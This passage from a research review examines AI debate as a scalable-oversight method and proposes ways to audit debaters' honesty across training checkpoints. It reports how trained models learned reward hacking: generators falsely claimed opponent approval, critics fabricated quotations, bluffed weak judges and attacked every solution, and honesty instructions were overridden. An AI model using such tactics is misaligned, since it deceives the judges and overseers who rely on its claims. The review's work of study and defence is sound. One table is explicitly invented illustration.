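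The researcher should then count the false claims that each version made. If the debaters who were free to lie hardly ever did, finding no difference in win rates is only weak evidence about whether lying helps a debater win. The judge must also not know which version is which, because a judge who knew that one debater had to be honest would trust it more.

How much dishonesty helps a debater also depends on how carefully the judge checks. Khan and colleagues tested this on 150 questions by editing finished transcripts to make one debater's verified quotations appear unverified. With an early prompt, the edits barely changed the judge's accuracy. With stricter instructions, accuracy was low when the correct side's quotations were marked unverified and high when the wrong side's were. This experiment comes closer to the missing test than the tournament does, because the sides and the arguments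 stayed the same. But the quotations were genuine, so it measured how much looking dishonest hurts a debater, not how much the debater might gain by inventing a better quotation.

### Debaters' choices and beliefs

The 2018 proposal let debaters choose their own answers. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues studied a version of this, which they call open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it prefers and its opponent argues for the other. They reused existing debates with assigned sides and looked up which answer the same model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave when asked directly. They then treated the debater assigned that answer as the one that had chosen its side.

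The model's preferred answer was correct for 88% of questions about a text, 84% of other written questions and 71% of questions with images. When it was wrong, judges were much more likely to notice in open debate than in a consultancy where the consultant argued for that answer. When it was right, judges were slightly less accurate in open debate.

This design separates what the model believes from what is correct. In 12% to 29% of questions, depending on the type, the debater on the correct side was arguing against the answer its own model preferred. That debater may have had more reason to say things it didn't believe than its opponent, which was arguing for a wrong answer it probably believed. Kenton and colleagues recorded the side each debater took and the answer its model preferred, but they didn't check either debater's statements, so they didn't measure whether the arguments were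 honest.

Models might also choose differently if they had a real choice and wanted to win. Some of the team behind the 2026 debate experiments gave models that choice in an earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025). They asked four models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, 300 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas. They asked each question five times, then reworded it, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. They treated those answers as the models' beliefs.

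The researchers then described a judge with the opposite view and asked each model which position it would prefer to defend. The models often switched to the judge's side, but rarely changed position when the question didn't describe the judge. Letting debaters choose a position therefore doesn't guarantee that they will defend what they believe.

In the debates, each model argued for both positions before a neutral judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four models had higher Elo ratings when they argued for the position they believed. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the claim that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. But when GPT-5 compared single arguments by the same model without being told what the model believed, it rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant, and found that they gave more evidence.

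The judge's own opinions could explain the higher ratings. When debaters wrote at the same time, the judge picked the same position in an average of 84.5% of its decisions on each question, whoever was defending it. If the judge tends to share the debaters' opinions, which is plausible for models with similar training, debaters will win more often with positions they believe because the judge already agrees. The researchers acknowledge that the judge's beliefs probably mattered but didn't measure them. Looking separately at questions where the judge and the debater disagree would help settle this.

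Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring lies, because it took the debaters' beliefs into account. But it measured whether debaters believed their overall position, not whether they believed the statements they used to defend it. A debater can invent a statistic to support a view it holds, or argue against its own view using only true statements.

When the debaters in the study took turns, the judge favoured the one who spoke second in all but one pairing of models. Experiments that compare honest and free debaters should therefore have both versions speak second equally often, or have them write at the same time as their opponents.

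### Collaboration instead of debate

If debaters are dishonest because they are trying to win, another option is to stop asking them to win. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two models that disagreed about a question work together to find the answer. In each turn, both models looked for the crux, the premise or step they disagreed about, and then each either kept its answer or adopted the other's. They stopped when they agreed or after five turns. A weaker model then read the discussion and gave the final answer.

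The researchers tested this on 620 expert-level questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly. Averaged over all the tests, the weaker model's accuracy was:

| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help from the stronger models | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| A collaborative discussion | 62.1% |

Collaboration beat debate in ten of twelve comparisons, but the judge rarely had to choose between answers, because the collaborating models agreed by the end in at least 96% of cases. GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 such cases, so most of its mistakes must have come from the models agreeing on a wrong answer. Always taking the more accurate model's answer in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than collaboration, though a judge wouldn't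 know in advance which model was more accurate.

Jiang and colleagues argue that debate rewards persuasion at the expense of honesty, but they didn't measure how honest the models' arguments were. They recorded the models' answers and confidence and assumed that the models would generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They accept that debate and collaboration are similarly vulnerable to a fundamentally dishonest model.

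Debate may have done worse for reasons other than dishonesty. Each debater defended the answer it had first given on its own, so neither had to argue for something it had rejected. The debaters also couldn't change their answers, while the collaborating models could. Letting either debater concede would show how much of the improvement came from being able to change answers, and counting false claims in both sets of transcripts would show whether collaboration made the models more truthful.

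The comparison between honest and free debaters would work here too. A researcher could tell one model to hold on to a wrong answer, either honestly or by any means, while the other follows the normal rules. A lie would mainly have to fool the other model to succeed, because the judge accepts almost anything the two models agree on.

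## Tracking debaters' honesty during training

A model that argues honestly before training may stop once training rewards it for winning. In a 2026 Google DeepMind experiment, Kenton and colleagues told a critic that its duty was "to the truth, not to winning at any cost" and that it should confirm correct solutions. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did. Training led to the same behaviour when the prompt instead asked for the strongest evidence against every solution.

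Training changed the critic, so an audit of only the untrained version would have missed the change. Auditors therefore need to score transcripts from several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training.

### Training a generator against a critic

Kenton and colleagues used mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. One model, in the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both generator and critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not changed during training and could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

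The judge voted eight times on each debate, and each debater's reward was its share of the votes. If the judge accepted the solution in six votes, the generator received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure accuracy. They limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and penalised the critic for going over.

They compared this with training a generator on the judge's votes alone, and with rewarding it directly for matching the known answers.

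| Source of the reward | Generator's peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Adding a critic closed 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. This gain of two percentage points is less certain than it looks. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that peak accuracy was higher with a critic, but they acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They also used each run's highest accuracy reading as its peak. Accuracy stayed near its peak for longer with a critic, so those runs had more chances to get a high reading by luck.

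The difference after the peak matters more in practice, because someone who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training. The generator's accuracy levelled off with a critic, but without one it fell while the judge's approval kept rising, which is a clear case of reward hacking.

The researchers tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Suppose three-quarters of solutions are correct, and a judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 90% of the wrong ones. The judge is right 70% of the time, but the coefficient is 0 because its verdicts don't depend on whether a solution is correct. In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

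All of these results depend on the word limits, without which the critic won on almost every problem.

### What the transcripts contained

Without a critic, the generator learned to deceive the judge. It confidently asserted unproven steps, claimed that problems were flawed, and added comments written as if the judge or an opponent had already approved the solution. Such comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. In one published solution, the generator wrote that its opponent "can't find flaws" when it had no opponent, which an auditor could count as a false claim without doing any mathematics.

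With a critic and the standard judge, the generator didn't show these habits late in training, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out steps that the generator had skipped, but also to complain about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether a number had to be real. These complaints rarely won a majority of the votes, but the reward still favors them because a complaint that wins one vote in eight earns 0.125, while conceding usually earns close to nothing.

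The critic behaved much worse when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its explanation to fewer than fifty words. The critic then relied mainly on bluffs, such as inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the generator had misread the problem, and these easily swayed the judge. The generator still became more accurate than one trained with the weakened judge and no critic.

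A critic told to mislead the weakened judge kept inventing errors throughout training and made the judge's verdicts worse, but the generator's accuracy improved about as much as it did against an ordinary critic. When the researchers told the generator to give wrong answers, it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. Training therefore overrode an instruction for the critic to be honest and an instruction for the generator to deceive, depending on what the judge rewarded.

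Kenton and colleagues describe their transcript analysis as qualitative and "partially automated". They report how often the generator impersonated others, but they didn't count the critic's false claims. They say the critic "routinely" fabricated quotations in front of the weakened judge, which could mean 30% of critiques or 90%. Readers can't estimate the rate from the appendix either, because its five examples were chosen to illustrate particular behaviours and only three of them include a critic.

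Invented quotations would be fairly easy to count here, because the solution the critic quotes appears in the same transcript. Software could search the solution for the quoted words, and a person could check the mismatches, since some would be the same formula written differently.

Other kinds of dishonesty need more careful reading. In one of the published debates, the generator solves a problem correctly and the critic asks the judge to look closely at a derivative. The paper calls this a vague bluff, but the critic describes the generator's argument fairly accurately and doesn't say that the derivative is wrong, so an auditor might find no false claim in the critique. The generator then replies that the critic "misrepresents my argument", which is closer to a false accusation, and an auditor who scored only the critic would miss it.

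In another debate, the critic claims that a correct solution contradicts itself when it rules out one value of *x*. The solution rules out that value for a good reason, and the judge checks the objection and dismisses it. The debate counts as a success for the judge even though the critique was spurious.

### A judge that rejected correct solutions

Another team ran a similar experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, and the main judge was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from the harder levels of MATH, a dataset of competition questions. In the short format, the critic responded once to the generator's solution. In the long format, the generator then defended its solution, and the critic replied a final time.

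The published results come from a single random seed, so another run could look different. The generator's accuracy on new problems rose in every condition. With the Llama judge, training with a critic did better than training with the judge alone and worse than training on known answers.

Meanwhile, the judge became much less accurate. In the long format, its share of correct verdicts fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the long format, it first agreed that a solution looked correct, then attacked it in its final turn, when the generator could no longer reply. The same thing happened more slowly when the judge was a copy of the debaters' model.

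The generator can improve even while the judge rejects most of its correct solutions, because training compares several solutions to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the average. Suppose, for illustration, that the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. The correct solutions still score higher on average. Accuracy can therefore rise even when most of the critic's objections are false.

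The researchers wrote that they would be more excited to measure truthfulness or honesty, but left this to later work because both are harder to define precisely. They published full transcripts for 20 randomly chosen problems at six checkpoints, enough for someone else to start an audit.

Kenton and colleagues point out that this team's debaters had almost mastered the problems before training, and think this led the team to limit the debaters' reasoning to 768 tokens. That could partly explain why the two judges fared so differently. But the models, judges and limits on the critic also differed, so we can't tell from comparing the two experiments which difference mattered.

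### Selecting critiques instead of training a critic

In 2026 Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested a substitute for training called best-of-N selection, in which a model writes many responses and the researchers keep the one the judge rates highest. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, at a cost of about $500. The judge, an open model called Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that each solution was correct. The researchers could then calculate how accurate the chosen solutions would be if either side, or both, had more responses to select from.

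The researchers tried this on 28 problems involving programming, formal proofs and grid puzzles. On the programming problems, choosing the solution that most impressed the judge lowered accuracy only when there was no critic. Choosing the most damaging critique instead of a random one made almost no difference. The effects were small compared with the sampling error, so the researchers call their results inconclusive on whether strengthening the critic helps.

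The study didn't measure honesty, and its prompt encouraged spurious critiques by forbidding the critic to admit that a solution was right. But the few published critiques show what an audit could add.

One problem is to find how many steps a random walk needs, on average, to visit every point on a branching network. The proposed formula is wrong, and the judge gave it no chance of being correct after reading the more effective of two critiques. In that critique, the critic claimed that for a centre with two neighbours, the formula gives 6 but the right answer is 4. The correct figure is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first neighbour, one to return, and an average of three more to reach the second. The counterexample was still valid and the judge's verdict was right, but the critic's figure was false.

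In another programming problem, even the most effective critique gave no input on which the wrong solution failed, and three of its seven calculated costs were wrong. These errors were probably honest mistakes, since the researchers had turned off the debaters' private reasoning to save money. On this problem, selecting more damaging critiques made the chosen solutions less accurate. Selecting for persuasiveness may favour real counterexamples when the critic can find them and confident errors when it can't, but two transcripts are weak evidence for that.

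Best-of-N selection is useful as an early warning. If the most persuasive of a critic's 50 responses contain more false claims than average, training will probably increase false claims too. If they don't, training could still increase them, because selection can only find tactics that the untrained model already uses sometimes. Training can also teach a model a trick that works on every problem, as the researchers acknowledge.

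### Debaters that did not learn

Training doesn't always change the debaters much. In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou trained models for prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras had proposed in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). This format is meant to stop a dishonest debater from splitting an argument into so many difficult parts that nobody can find the flaw. The prover breaks a claim into smaller ones. The estimator gives a probability that each smaller claim is true, but doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it disputes, and they repeat the process until they reach something easy to check.

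Guan and Hou tried this on QuALITY stories, mostly with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They updated the estimator every round to make its probabilities more accurate, and the prover every fifth round to increase its reward. Stronger models checked the final claims.

According to Guan and Hou's abstract, the debaters "converge to degenerate strategies", either exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or having debates that convey no information. The results fit the second description better. The prover barely changed from its starting model, its reward was usually negative, and the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% without a clear trend. In a published debate between larger models, the estimator gives every claim a probability close to 0.5, and the prover's smaller claims have little to do with the original one. The debaters seem to have failed to learn the game rather than learned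 to deceive. Guan and Hou acknowledge that they had no measure of whether the prover was hiding flaws.

In their study's runs without training, the estimator sometimes got a perfect Brier score of 0 because it hadn't given a valid probability. If 90 valid answers average 0.25 and ten invalid ones count as 0, the overall score falls to 0.225 and looks better than it is. An honesty audit would make the same mistake if it treated an empty or unreadable critique as free of false claims, so auditors should count invalid responses separately.

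### Setting up a checkpoint audit

An audit during training should use problems that are not in the training data, and it should use the same ones at every checkpoint. Otherwise a change in the rate of false claims could come from easier or harder problems.

The critic also needs a fixed set of solutions to respond to. Suppose a critic attacks every solution throughout training, and the generator's accuracy rises from 62% to 75%. The share of debates with a spurious critique will also rise from 62% to 75%, although the critic hasn't changed. The auditor can avoid this by saving some correct and wrong solutions before training and giving them to the critic at every checkpoint.

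The results might look like this (all figures invented):

| | Before training | 25% | 50% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the generator's new solutions | 62% | 72% | 75% | 75% |
| Saved wrong solutions that the critic disputes | 55% | 90% | 97% | 98% |
| Saved correct solutions that the critic disputes | 10% | 70% | 92% | 95% |
| Critiques with an invented quotation | 1% | 12% | 30% | 41% |

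By the end of training, the critic's objections were almost worthless as evidence, and many included invented quotations. Before training, the critic was 45 points more likely to dispute a wrong solution than a correct one, but by the end it was only 3 points more likely. The first row alone would still suggest a successful training run, and the second row looks even better.

A trained generator may write solutions that bring out different behaviour in the critic than saved solutions do, so the auditor should also score debates between the current generator and the current critic. Kenton and colleagues also matched each debater against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. The generator's win rate improved until about 40% of the way through training and the critic's until about 25%. An auditor could score honesty in the same mixed pairs to see which debater's training caused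 a change.

Those figures also suggest that most checkpoints should come early in training, because an auditor who compared only the halfway point with the end would have missed most of the learning in that experiment.

Each role and each turn needs its own honesty score, because a single rate for the whole transcript could stay level while the generator's solutions became more honest and its rebuttals less so. Kenton and colleagues saw something like this with the weakened judge. When they let the generator reply to the critic, its first turn improved, but it resorted to capital letters and accusations in its rebuttals. Separate scores would also show when a critic is fair in its first turn but dishonest in its last.

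Neutral questions can also help separate lies from mistakes during training, if the auditor asks each checkpoint outside the debate whether the solution is correct. Kenton and colleagues used the known answers to train another critic to classify solutions, and it learned reasonably well. This shows that the model could learn to recognise correct solutions, but not that the critic in the debates knew which ones were correct.

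The critic's private reasoning, which the judge doesn't see, is another source of evidence. A critic that concludes privately that a solution is right and then calls it wrong is almost certainly lying. The absence of such an admission doesn't prove that the critic was sincere.

Because one model played both roles, the auditor should also run a general honesty test, such as the MASK benchmark, at each checkpoint. A rise in lying outside debates would suggest that habits the model learned as a critic had spread.

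With 200 critiques at each checkpoint, a rise from 10% to 20% in the share containing invented quotations has a margin of error of about 7 points. Using the same problems at every checkpoint usually narrows the margin. But it accounts only for the choice of problems, and another training run might produce a different critic. Measuring how much runs differ requires repeating the training.

### Keeping the honesty score out of the reward

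Subtracting an automatic checker's count of false claims from a debater's reward could teach the debater to satisfy the checker rather than to be more honest.

Kenton and colleagues suspect that a model trained strongly against any fixed source of reward will learn to exploit that source's flaws, however intelligent the source is, unless something else prevents it. In every version of the experiment they tried, a single model trained on a judge's verdicts learned to fool the judge. An honesty checker is also a fixed source of reward, so the same should apply to it, though they didn't test one.

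Suppose 100 critiques contain 30 false claims and the checker catches 24 of them. After training with a penalty for each one it catches, the critiques still contain 30 false claims, but they are now of kinds that the checker usually misses, and it catches only 6. The honesty score has improved by 75% and the critic is no more honest. (These numbers are invented.)

Testing on new problems wouldn't reveal that debaters had learned to fool the honesty checker. Kenton and colleagues found that the gap between rewards on training problems and rewards on new ones was much smaller when the rewards came from a judge than when they came from known answers. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a trick that fools an honesty checker in training will fool it on new problems too. The auditor therefore needs a second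 checker that works differently, as well as regular checks by people, and neither should influence training.

A critic could also improve its score by making fewer checkable claims. If it only asked the judge to look closely at one step, it would pass easily, even if it knew the step was sound. Researchers should therefore report the number of checkable claims in each critique alongside the share that are false.

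Using the score to choose which checkpoint to release is safer than training on it, but it still favours checkpoints that score well by chance or by being evasive. If researchers choose the highest-scoring of twenty checkpoints, they should measure its honesty again on new problems with the second checker before reporting it.

### Proposed remedies

Training overrode the critic's instruction to be honest. Kenton and colleagues also told the judge to ignore persuasive language and warned it that the critic had instructions to find flaws even in correct solutions, but the weakened judge still believed the bluffs.

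A better judge seems more promising. The critic relied much less on fabrication with the standard judge, presumably because fabrication worked less often. But this only helps while the judge can check the critic's claims, and debate is supposed to be useful when the judge knows less than the debaters.

Giving the generator a rebuttal raised the weakened judge's accuracy close to what the standard judge had achieved without a rebuttal, but it did not stop the critic from bluffing.

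The team that used Qwen debaters suggested penalizing a critic heavily when the generator can show that its critique is spurious. The critic currently loses nothing by trying such a critique, which is the root of the problem. An older proposal, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, gives one point for winning an exchange and takes away two for losing it. If conceding scores zero, a critic gains on average from an objection only when its chance of winning is above two-thirds. If losing took away four points, that chance would have to be above 80%.

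The penalty has two weaknesses. First, it also deters honest critics. A critic that has found a real flaw but has only a 60% chance of convincing the judge would do better not to report it. Second, someone has to decide which critiques are spurious. The generator has an obvious incentive to call every critique spurious, and the critic may have fooled the judge. Researchers could apply the penalty only to problems with known answers, but the critic might learn to recognise those problems and make spurious critiques of the rest.

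This kind of scoring also gives the debaters a reason not to challenge each other. Each contested exchange lowers their combined score by one point, so both could score higher over a long debate by ignoring each other's false claims. According to the proposal, honest play is an equilibrium if the debate is likely enough to continue. But there may also be worse equilibria, and training may not find the honest one. An audit of this remedy would have to count unchallenged falsehoods as well as spurious critiques.

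The same team also suggested having both debaters write their final statements at the same time, so the critic couldn't save its attack for a turn that only it gets. This would make the debate fairer, but neither debater could answer a falsehood in the other's final statement, so it would probably work better with a ban on new evidence in the last round.

Another option is to reward the critic for leading the judge to the right verdict, which requires known answers during training. When Kenton and colleagues tried this, the critic improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to sway for the critic to learn much. This is discouraging for training honest critics, because it suggests that learning to persuade this judge of the truth was harder than learning to attack everything.

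Leaving a critic untrained is the simplest way to avoid teaching it to lie. Arcadia Alignment's results suggest that an untrained critic may be good enough, since strengthening the critic hardly changed which solutions won. But in preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that training a generator against a fixed critic worked no better than using no critic. A generator can also learn to exploit a fixed critic. The two results come from different models, problems and methods, and Arcadia Alignment's selection put much less pressure on the generator than full training would. Researchers could compare the two approaches directly by training one generator against a fixed critic and another against a critic that learns, then reporting the generators' accuracy and the critics' false claims at every checkpoint.
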